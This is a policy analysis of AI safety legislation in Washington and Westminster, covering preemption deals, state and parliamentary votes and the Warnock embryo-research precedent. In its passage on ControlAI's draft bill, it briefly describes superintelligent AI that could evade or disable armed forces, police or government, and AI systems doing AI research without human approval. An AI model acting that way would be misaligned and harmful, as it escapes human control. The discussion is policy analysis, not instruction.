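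Developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors within a year and then every six months. Fines would have reached $1 million a day for each violation. In return, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws would still have applied.

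The draft had three sponsors from each party. The other Republicans were Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and the other Democrats were Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Despite the even split, three Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI, including Lieu, said on the day the draft came out that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and ARI, the advocacy group that had polled Republicans on testing. In a letter on June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws.

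Opponents on the right disliked different parts of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports Roy's rejection of preemption and a complaint from NetChoice, a technology industry group, that the audits would endanger trade secrets. Scalise liked preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for a bill.

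Each sponsor had found the faction in the other party willing to trade, but those factions may be too small to pass anything. The example below divides a Senate of 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans into four invented groups that vote as blocs.

| Invented group | Moratorium, no federal duties | Ceiling with audits | Floor with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Democrats willing to trade | No | Yes | Yes |
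| 36 Democrats who would keep state laws | No | No | Yes |
| 30 Republicans who want one national rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| 14 Republicans who defend state powers | No | No | Yes |
| **Votes in favour** | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The ceiling with audits is the most evenly bipartisan of the three, with 20 Democrats and 30 Republicans in favour, but it falls ten votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The totals for the floor and the ceiling are both optimistic. Many conservatives who defend state powers also dislike new federal regulators, and if ten of the 14 in this group voted no, the floor would get exactly 60 votes. Some deregulators would share NetChoice's view of the audits and oppose the ceiling.

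Lieu made much the same point about the real draft, telling reporters that a sponsor has "to build a consensus" among members and outside groups. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders. In Curry and Lee's study, nearly all the successful priorities had the backing of at least the majority party's leaders.

### Whether the trade was a good one

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet but a net loss as written. He argues for federal rules partly because the state laws are weak. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, and its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors would compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and withdraw licences. California's law has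 a similar gap, because xAI can comply by publishing a bare, general framework. Bullock also thinks that only the federal government could handle AI if it became a grave threat to national security, and that the government would need years of practice first.

But he also considered the preemption clause vague. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how broadly courts would interpret it. Readers disagreed even about whether Illinois's frontier law would survive. The Washington Examiner reported that it would, while FPF, a think tank on privacy and technology, predicted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) that the clause would most affect the frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York. Trahan's office took the same view as FPF, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

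Bullock predicted that most AI safety groups would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if the preemption covered only subjects on which Congress was writing its own rules. The sponsors soon tested that prediction by splitting the draft into 11 bills for the committees that handle each subject and, on July 23, introducing the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the preemption as limited to new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate those who deploy or use AI. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law that would be preempted.

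The bill also restricts the federal government. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model called Fable 5. Under FRONTIER, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order from the commerce secretary. The order would need a written finding and expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. Republicans who dislike both regulation and improvised orders would have some reason to support this limit.

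Bullock's prediction held up fairly well. *What They're Saying*, a set of reactions selected by Lori Trahan's office, quotes him calling FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and several safety groups calling it an improvement on the June draft. The policy director of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits, praised the narrower preemption, although AVERI still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Safety groups' objections to preemption seem to have shrunk by late July, but the bill had no hearing that summer. Obernolte was hoping for one in November.

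### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

The midterms changed what Democrats could ask for. On November 19 Trahan published a new summary of FRONTIER that turned its federal standard from a ceiling into a floor, so that it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version also adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

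Lieu had moved in the same direction. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that by November 2026 he would reject any bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. Democrats now had less need to make concessions for Republican votes in the House, which left more of them free to agree with him.

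*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two others from the same weeks, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
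| Federal standards | None that bind | Approval needed before release | Binding safety standards |
| Distinctive feature | Fewest detailed instructions | Licences for advanced models | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to third parties |
| Lead sponsors | 1 Democrat | 1 Democrat | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican |

The three bills together have four Democrats and one Republican as lead sponsors, whereas the June draft had three from each party. The new count could change, because Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November and was still talking to Obernolte. So far, though, the bills have become stronger as they have lost Republican sponsors.

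Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican, joined Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia on the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office, Maloy says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Because the bill sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, she can present a new federal regulator to conservatives as a defence of their states. Her support doesn't offer the same reassurance to deregulators, who want federal law to stop states from setting their own safeguards.

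A floor can also be hard to apply. If a state requires wider audits every two years and the federal law requires narrower ones every year, it is unclear which is more protective. Companies would probably ask the courts to decide, and the uncertainty might last for years. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association behind the $600 billion estimate, argues that the real goal is a "harmonized national approach." Under a floor, companies could still face a different rule in every state that chose to go further.

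Audits have become less of a concession. The accord that company heads signed with Trump in September included voluntary outside audits, according to AP, and a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31. A Democrat who gave up state laws in exchange for audits would get something the administration already asks for, though a later president could drop the request but not a statutory requirement.

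Anthropic has backed state laws, but the federal bill it has circulated privately would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER covers the same three areas. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge.

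### How state legislators voted

Republicans in Congress have never had to vote on a frontier safety law. Republicans in state legislatures have, and they have divided.

California Democrats split before the Republicans did. In 2024 SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill with the disputed kill switch, passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Devon Mathis, a Republican, spoke in favour of it.

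The Senate voted on Wiener's next bill, SB 53, before and after he added duties on developers, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The first version would have set up a public computing cluster and protected whistleblowers. It passed 37 to 0 in May 2025, with all ten Republican senators in favor (California Legislature, 2025). In July Wiener added a requirement that developers publish safety frameworks, and in September the Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Unless some Democrats voted no, eight of the ten Republicans switched from yes to no.

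| Vote | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | 27–0 | 10–0 |
| California SB 53, Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | Probably none against | Probably 8 of 10 against |
| New York RAISE Act, Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | 37–0 | 21–1 |
| New York RAISE Act, Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22 | 95–0 | 24–22 |

The change in California fits the finding from earlier state laws that Republicans object more to the policy tool than to the problem. But some senators may have been reacting to Trump, whose July 2025 AI plan, released between the two votes, proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

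The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7, with fourteen members not voting. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists at least two Republicans in favour, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez. A California bill needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no and is harder to use in an attack advertisement.

New York's figures are more encouraging for supporters of a cross-party law. Most Republicans in both chambers voted for the RAISE Act, although those in the Assembly were closely split. The bill they voted on was stronger than the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, days after Trump's order. But Democrats could have passed it without them, and a minority party's leaders have little reason to demand loyalty on a vote they cannot win.

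Utah, where Republicans hold large majorities, is a test without that problem. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblowers' right to sue. It cleared a House committee with no votes against it. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia says he withdrew it.

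Democrats had no part in stopping that bill. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. AI may have had little to do with the result, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost his primary the same month.

Fiefia signed the state lawmakers' letter against the three-year preemption, and he runs a task force on state AI policy with a Vermont Democrat. He plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027. But at a debate on December 1, he wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That division is close to the one Obernolte and Trahan drew in July, before it was replaced on the floor.

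## Routes to a cross-party vote in the UK Parliament

UK ministers do not have to bargain over state laws, and they do not need opposition votes if they have a majority. Campaigners still want support from several parties because it can push ministers into introducing a bill they would rather avoid, and it can protect a law after the government changes, as it protected the Climate Change Act for 17 years.

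### Why most votes follow party

Each week a party's whips send its members of Parliament (MPs) a list of coming business, with each item underlined once, twice or three times. Under a three-line whip, MPs must attend and vote as told unless the whips have agreed to an absence.

Ministers have to vote with the government or resign, under a convention called collective responsibility. The law allows up to 95 paid ministers in the Commons, which is nearly a quarter of Labour's 403 MPs, and their unpaid parliamentary aides must also vote with the government or resign. Backbenchers, who hold no such post, have more freedom, though leaders sometimes suspend those who rebel. Keir Starmer suspended seven Labour MPs in July 2024, weeks after winning an election, because they had voted to end the two-child limit on benefits.

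MPs vote with their party partly because they fear punishment, but also because they mostly agree with the party they joined and know that most of their voters chose the party rather than the candidate. Like members of Congress, they also rely on trusted colleagues when they haven't studied a subject.

About 80 Labour MPs would have to vote with a united opposition to defeat Andy Burnham's government. Rebellions that large are rare, partly because ministers tend to give way first. In June 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment against cuts to disability benefits. Ministers withdrew the main cut shortly before the vote on July 1, and the rest of the bill passed by 335 to 260, with 49 Labour MPs voting against it. Supporters of AI legislation could organise in the same way, but rebels can block or change a government bill much more easily than they can make ministers write one.

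### Who allows a free vote

On a free vote, a party does not tell its MPs how to vote. Each party decides for itself, so one party may whip a vote that another leaves free. The prime minister and cabinet decide for the governing party, including whether ministers may vote as they like.

No rule lists the subjects that qualify for a free vote. By custom they include matters of conscience such as the death penalty, abortion, embryo research and laws on sexuality. Leaders also allow free votes when they expect a whip to fail. Gordon Brown's Labour government meant to whip its 2008 embryology bill, then allowed free votes on the most disputed parts after several Catholic ministers objected. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, who led Labour in opposition, gave his MPs a free vote on air strikes in Syria, which few people would call a traditional conscience issue, because many of his senior colleagues disagreed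 with him. In that vote, 66 Labour MPs supported the strikes.

An MP's party is a good guide to how they will vote even on a free vote, when the party gives no instructions. Philip Cowley and Mark Stuart, who study parliamentary rebellions, found in *Party Rules, OK?* (2010) that party was the best guide to how MPs voted in the free votes on the 2008 embryology bill. MPs also divided by party on two other well-known free votes.

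| Free vote on the principle of the bill | Labour in favour | Conservatives in favour | Liberal Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, February 2013 | 217 of 239 (91%) | 127 of 263 (48%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
| Assisted dying, November 2024 | 234 of 381 (61%) | 23 of 115 (20%) | 61 of 72 (85%) |

Guessing that all 568 MPs from these three parties who voted on assisted dying had voted in favour would be right for about 56% of them. Guessing that every Conservative had voted against and the rest in favour would be right for about 68%. On a whipped vote, guessing by party would be right nearly every time.

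Secret whipping need not explain the remaining party effect. People with conservative views on family and religion are more likely to join the Conservatives. Leaders also signal their views to MPs through their own votes, and Burnham stayed away from the latest vote on assisted dying because he did not want to "unduly influence the debate". Most Labour MPs supported the 2024 bill and most Conservatives opposed it, so the free vote produced partisan conflict, but it was mild, with a fifth of Conservatives supporting the bill.

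### Bills from backbenchers

An MP who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill in three ways. The most valuable is the ballot, a draw held early in each parliamentary session (usually about a year). The 20 winners get priority on the few Fridays that the Commons sets aside for these bills. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP can make a short speech for a new law on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber is busy and reporters are watching, and an opponent can reply. MPs can also present a bill without a speech.

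Members of the House of Lords, called peers, can also introduce bills and have their own ballot. Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, proposed a bill to make the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, an independent body set up by law, but he was unlucky in the ballot.

Backbenchers already use ballot places for subjects close to AI. Damian Hinds, a Conservative, is using his for a bill that would require operators of certain automated software to register and meet duties on how the software uses other people's online material, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026).

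Few of these bills become law, mainly because the government controls most of the timetable. The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* explains that a private member's bill has no programme order, which normally fixes the dates for a government bill's later stages in the Commons. It also dies if it has not finished by the end of the session, whereas a government bill can continue into the next one. Opponents can therefore defeat a private member's bill by talking until the Friday sitting ends. To stop them, supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate, on a day when most MPs would rather be in their constituencies. If the Commons does not reach a bill, a single MP can stop it going through without debate by shouting "object".

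Ministers can remove these obstacles. Harold Wilson's Labour government gave extra time to the Liberal MP David Steel's bill to legalise abortion, and it passed on free votes in 1967. According to the Institute for Government, such cases were largely an exception, and most successful private members' bills now make narrow technical changes or are "handout" bills, which the government writes for a friendly backbencher.

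### Amendments in the Lords

No party has a majority in the Lords, and many members belong to no party, so the government is more likely to lose a vote on an amendment there than in the Commons. If the amendment passes, the bill returns to the Commons, where MPs can accept the change, reject it or propose an alternative. Unless they accept it, the bill goes back and forth between the Houses, a process known as "ping-pong", until both agree on the same text.

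AI has already caused one long exchange between the Lords and the Commons. AI and copyright dominated the last stages of the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Beeban Kidron, a film director and non-party peer, wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Peers backed her by 289 to 118 on May 19 and voted for versions of the amendment several times, but the government used its Commons majority to remove it each time. The Lords gave way in June without winning the disclosure rule, though ministers promised reports on copyright and on the economic effects of their options.

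Peers eventually give way partly because the Parliament Acts let the Commons pass a bill without them after a delay of about a year. The Institute for Government notes that governments have rarely needed the Acts, most recently to ban fox hunting in 2004. A Lords amendment is therefore most useful when some government MPs support it and ministers want the rest of their bill quickly. The amendment must also fall within the subject of a bill already before Parliament.

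### Committees that work before a vote

Select committees are groups of backbenchers that investigate a subject or a government department. The parties share the seats in proportion to their strength in the Commons, and the main committees usually try to agree on a single report. MPs of different parties can therefore settle on a position before their whips have one. But a committee cannot bring a bill to a vote. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, has called for a new AI bill. The government has to reply, but it does not have to write the bill.

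In joint pre-legislative scrutiny, the government publishes a draft bill, and a committee of MPs and peers from several parties takes evidence on it and suggests changes. Ministers have not yet publicly committed to a final text, so they can accept an opponent's idea without appearing to lose.

Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, asked for this kind of committee on AI in June 2026, in a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). He had served on the one that examined what became the Communications Act 2003 and called it one of the great experiences of his life. Such committees take time, though, and in the same debate Lord Harper, a Conservative, cited the Online Safety Act as an example to avoid, because AI would have moved on while Parliament was still debating the law.

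### Embryo research, from Warnock to 2015

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of doctors, lawyers, scientists and others on what the law should allow.

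The Warnock committee's 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People who thought that an embryo had full human rights from conception did not accept this argument for the limit, and three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research. But scientists could follow the rule without settling the moral question, and an inspector could check compliance by counting the days since fertilisation.

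In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for the principle of a private member's bill that would have banned human embryo research, introduced by Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist. Supporters of the research then used up the time available until the bill failed. On one Friday the Labour MP Dennis Skinner spent hours on a motion to call a by-election. Most backbenchers' bills are stopped by the same obstacles, and in this case the delay gave scientists five more years to make their case.

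Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority for embryo research in 1985, so researchers could point to rules that already worked. Patients and scientists lobbied MPs together. In April 1990, days before the main Commons vote, doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease.

The government wrote its own bill, which guaranteed parliamentary time, but took the unusual step of including two versions of the clause on embryo research. One banned the research, and the other allowed it under licence on embryos up to 14 days old. MPs and peers chose between them in free votes. The bill became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

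| Vote | For research or treatment | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, Powell's bill, February 1985 | 66 | 238 | 22% |
| Lords, choice of clause, February 1990 | 234 | 80 | 75% |
| Commons, choice of clause, April 1990 | 364 | 193 | 65% |
| Commons, mitochondrial donation, February 2015 | 382 | 128 | 75% |
| Lords, mitochondrial donation, February 2015 | 280 | 48 | 85% |

Some of the apparent shift in MPs' views between 1985 and 1990 comes from differences in who voted. Only 304 MPs voted in 1985, compared with 557 in 1990, and there was a general election in between. Many MPs who would have supported research in 1985 may have been absent because the vote was held on a Friday.

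Mitochondrial donation tested the settlement again. Doctors use it to prevent some inherited diseases by combining the parents' DNA with a donor's egg, which supplies the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. The child therefore has a small amount of DNA from a third person. A Labour government had amended the law in 2008 to let ministers permit the technique later by regulations. Experts for the licensing authority reviewed its safety three times, and the authority consulted the public. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats then put the regulations to free votes. Parliament cannot amend regulations of this kind, so opponents could not delay them with amendments, but they complained that the Commons debated them for only 90 minutes.

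Governments of different parties built on the same embryo law for 25 years. It helped that neither main party had a long-held position on embryos, that embryo research was a small part of the economy, and that cabinets could accept either result.

### Assisted dying without a government sponsor

The cabinet was also divided over assisted dying, but Starmer's government stayed neutral and left the subject to a backbencher. The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater came first in the 2024 ballot for private members' bills and introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for help to die.

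| Free vote in the Commons | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of the bill, November 29, 2024 | 330 | 275 | +55 |
| Final Commons vote, June 20, 2025 | 314 | 291 | +23 |
| Revived bill, September 11, 2026 | 270 | 286 | −16 |

Leadbeater's bill passed the Commons, but peers proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and the Lords spent 14 days on it in committee without finishing. The bill ran out of time on April 24, and Charlie Falconer, its sponsor in the Lords, accused opponents of "pure obstructionism" (Euronews, 2026). The opponents had substantial concerns, including pressure on vulnerable people and how reliably doctors can predict death. But because the bill had no government timetable, they could stop it without persuading a majority of peers, or even having a final vote.

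Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, came second in the next ballot and brought the bill back. Her supporters planned to use the Parliament Acts if the Lords blocked it. The Acts would apply if the Commons passed the same bill in two successive sessions, though nobody had ever used them for a private member's bill. The text had to be practically identical to the one the Commons had already passed, so MPs who wanted more safeguards could only suggest them for the Lords to consider.

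MPs rejected the revived bill by 16 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Since June 2025, the number of votes in favour had fallen by 44 and the number against by five. These totals suggest the bill lost mainly because some earlier supporters did not vote, rather than because opposition grew. Some MPs may also have switched sides, but the totals don't show how many.

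The Institute for Government argued afterwards, in *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns*, that the subject deserved a better process than the private members' system. Jersey, a self-governing island, took a route closer to Warnock's. Its government convened a citizens' jury in 2021 after a public petition, and the jury recommended allowing assisted dying in some circumstances. The government then wrote the bill itself, and the island's assembly approved it in February 2026.

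A British government bill would have been less likely to run out of time, but it could still have lost, because a bill on an issue that splits every party can win a majority one year and lose the next.

### The Holmes and Sobel bills

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords in November 2023. Peers passed it in May 2024, but it died in the Commons when Rishi Sunak called a general election that month. Holmes reintroduced it on March 4, 2025. The official record, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), lists only a first reading, a formal step with no debate. The parliamentary session ended in spring 2026.

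Holmes's main proposal is an AI Authority that would coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy. He also proposes rules on transparency, labelling, auditing and the use of copyrighted work (Holmes, 2026). Only some of this is AI safety legislation, since much of it concerns job applicants, artists and benefit claimants rather than the developers of frontier models.

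The Lords was a favourable place to introduce the bill, but a peer's bill that reaches the Commons has to wait for Friday debating time behind the bills of MPs who won the ballot. Lord Holmes needed a government that wanted a cross-sector law, and neither Conservative nor Labour ministers did. In the June 2026 debate that he opened, the Labour minister Baroness Lloyd said that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by regulators who already know the sector.

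On September 8, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to propose a bill banning artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies politicians in several countries about the risk of human extinction, drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes. ControlAI's published text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to national security because it can displace, evade or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

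The draft has three main parts:

- Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system, or helps to, could face life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- Ministers would have to keep a register of the main suppliers of computing power for AI, who would record their customers. They would also have to set precautions against models gaining four dangerous skills, such as hacking or manipulating people without meaningful human direction.
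- A separate offence, with the same penalties, would cover AI systems that carry out AI research to a substantial extent without a person approving each main stage.

Sobel's bill had a poor chance from the start. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, and such bills come behind ballot bills on Fridays, so its second reading, the debate on its principle, was set for November 13 with no guaranteed time. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also cites the lack of parliamentary time and government support as obstacles.

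Sobel seems to have wanted to put pressure on the government more than to pass a law immediately. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, written before he introduced the bill, he argued that it would make the government "reckon with" the threat. Three days after his speech, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians and 15 former ministers. Among them were John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, who rarely appear on the same list. The signatures show that support is broad, but not how many of the other MPs would vote for the bill.

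The Commons agenda for that same Tuesday included an example of the other kind of procedure, a motion on a joint committee for the draft Conversion Practices Bill (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). MPs also disagree within their parties on this subject, but ministers wanted a law on it, so MPs and peers had a government draft to work on.

### Could AI safety be a matter of conscience?

Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, has repeatedly asked the government to appoint a commission on AI like Warnock's. In a January 2026 Lords debate, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker took up her point that Warnock's committee had proposed a limit on embryo research before scientists could reach it. The speaker thought superintelligent AI was at the same stage.

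Whether to build machines that people may be unable to control is partly a question of how much risk a generation may impose on others, and expertise in computing does not settle it. In the June debate the Bishop of Hereford quoted the Pope on human dignity and described AI regulation as a restraint on power for the common good. Views also crossed party lines. Labour peers pressed their own minister to act. Of the six Conservatives who spoke, Lord Holmes and Lord Black wanted legislation soon, while Lord Young opposed any new regulator.

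Yet Young and the other sceptics made mostly economic arguments. He feared that rules would burden new companies and that Britain would lose its place as third in the world in AI. Lord Markham, who speaks for the same party, called AI a winner-takes-all contest. Supporters of regulation also made economic arguments, and Holmes promised that clear rules would be good for innovators and investors. The government, too, sees AI regulation largely in economic terms. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a forthcoming bill on regulating for growth.

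Ministers can be neutral in votes on embryos or the end of life because neither result would upset their main plans, but they can hardly be neutral about a law that might drive AI laboratories abroad. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, is based in London, and the part of ControlAI's draft on AI systems that do AI research could make some of DeepMind's current work a crime. The controls needed to enforce a ban on machines that nobody has yet built would be industrial policy, even though the ban itself sounds like a question of conscience.

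The Warnock comparison also has a practical weakness. An embryologist on day 13 knows that the experiment is legal, but a developer training a model cannot know in advance whether the model will be able to disable the police, and experts would disagree about whether it had made a "material improvement" in hacking. The draft uses things that inspectors can measure, such as computing power, to monitor developers rather than to set the legal limit. MPs would find a free vote easier if a commission first gave them a limit as clear as 14 days.

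Sobel's case rests on national security, which suggests a different procedure, because governments normally write security bills themselves and whip them. That would suit testing and incident reporting, where Labour's majority is large enough to pass a bill and the opposition might well agree. The 1990 Act suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The government could whip a bill containing those duties but give MPs a free vote between two clauses on the most dangerous research, one banning it and one licensing it. Ministers would offer that choice only if they could accept either result, and they have already rejected one of them for superintelligence.

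A commission would be easier for them to accept because it commits nobody to a ban, but it would be slow. Warnock's committee began work in 1982, and the Act received royal assent more than eight years later, in November 1990. On that timetable, a commission appointed in January 2027 would lead to a law in the spring of 2035. Lord Tarassenko told peers in June that Anthropic put the chance of AI systems improving themselves by 2028 at more than 50%.

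## AI safety at Westminster, compared with Washington

Labour once planned to regulate frontier AI without waiting for a commission, and its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's programme, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. Nearly two and a half years later, ministers have not published such a bill, though they have put a clause about AI agents into a cyber security bill.

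In 2024 the Conservatives, unlike Labour, did not promise binding rules on AI. Rishi Sunak's government had hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, but it left regulation to existing bodies. The two parties have come closer since then, mainly because Labour grew more cautious in office. In January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, launched a plan that stressed AI's economic opportunities. The next month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

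Campaign groups and backbenchers kept asking for the missing bill. PauseAI UK (2026), which wants to pause frontier AI development, told a Commons committee that it had coordinated a letter from over 60 politicians about the safety commitments AI companies had made in Seoul. ControlAI ran a larger campaign.

### The names on ControlAI's list

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. Its signatories welcome specialised AI for science and medicine, warn that superintelligent systems would endanger national security, and ask ministers to keep their promise of binding rules. By late July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed the campaign, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

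That figure overstates the support at Westminster. Of the 120 people on the list in the spring, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no say over a UK law on AI. The rest were 44 MPs and 44 peers. The table shows how many of the MPs belong to each party and how many MPs that party elected in 2024.

| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
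| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Alliance and SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |

MPs from eight parties signed, but support is thin in the largest ones. Of the 604 Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, 29 signed, compared with 15 of the 20 MPs from the smaller parties on the list. A party that does not expect to form a UK government can ask for regulation without worrying much about investment. Three Conservatives signed, whereas about seven would have at Labour's rate. With numbers this small, the shortfall could be due to chance or to whom the campaigners approached first.

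Conservative signatories are more common among peers, more than a dozen of whom signed, including Viscount Camrose, AI minister under Sunak. By Calvert's reasoning, his signature should count for more than a long-standing campaigner's because he had served in a government that chose not to legislate. But peers never face an election, so signing is less politically risky for them than for MPs.

Signing the statement carries little political risk for Labour MPs too, since its demand was already in their manifesto. It also leaves the details open. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place", all of which many opponents of a new regulator could accept.

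### AI in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules that Britain inherited from the European Union on the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and health. It extends them to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), these bodies would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

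Members who wanted AI rules tried to attach them to the bill because it was a government bill with guaranteed time, although ministers had not written it with frontier AI in mind. This resembles what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping, with cyber security as the friendly policy area. In February 2026, a Conservative shadow minister proposed an amendment on reporting incidents that involve AI. The Labour minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not single out one source of risk, and the shadow minister withdrew the amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

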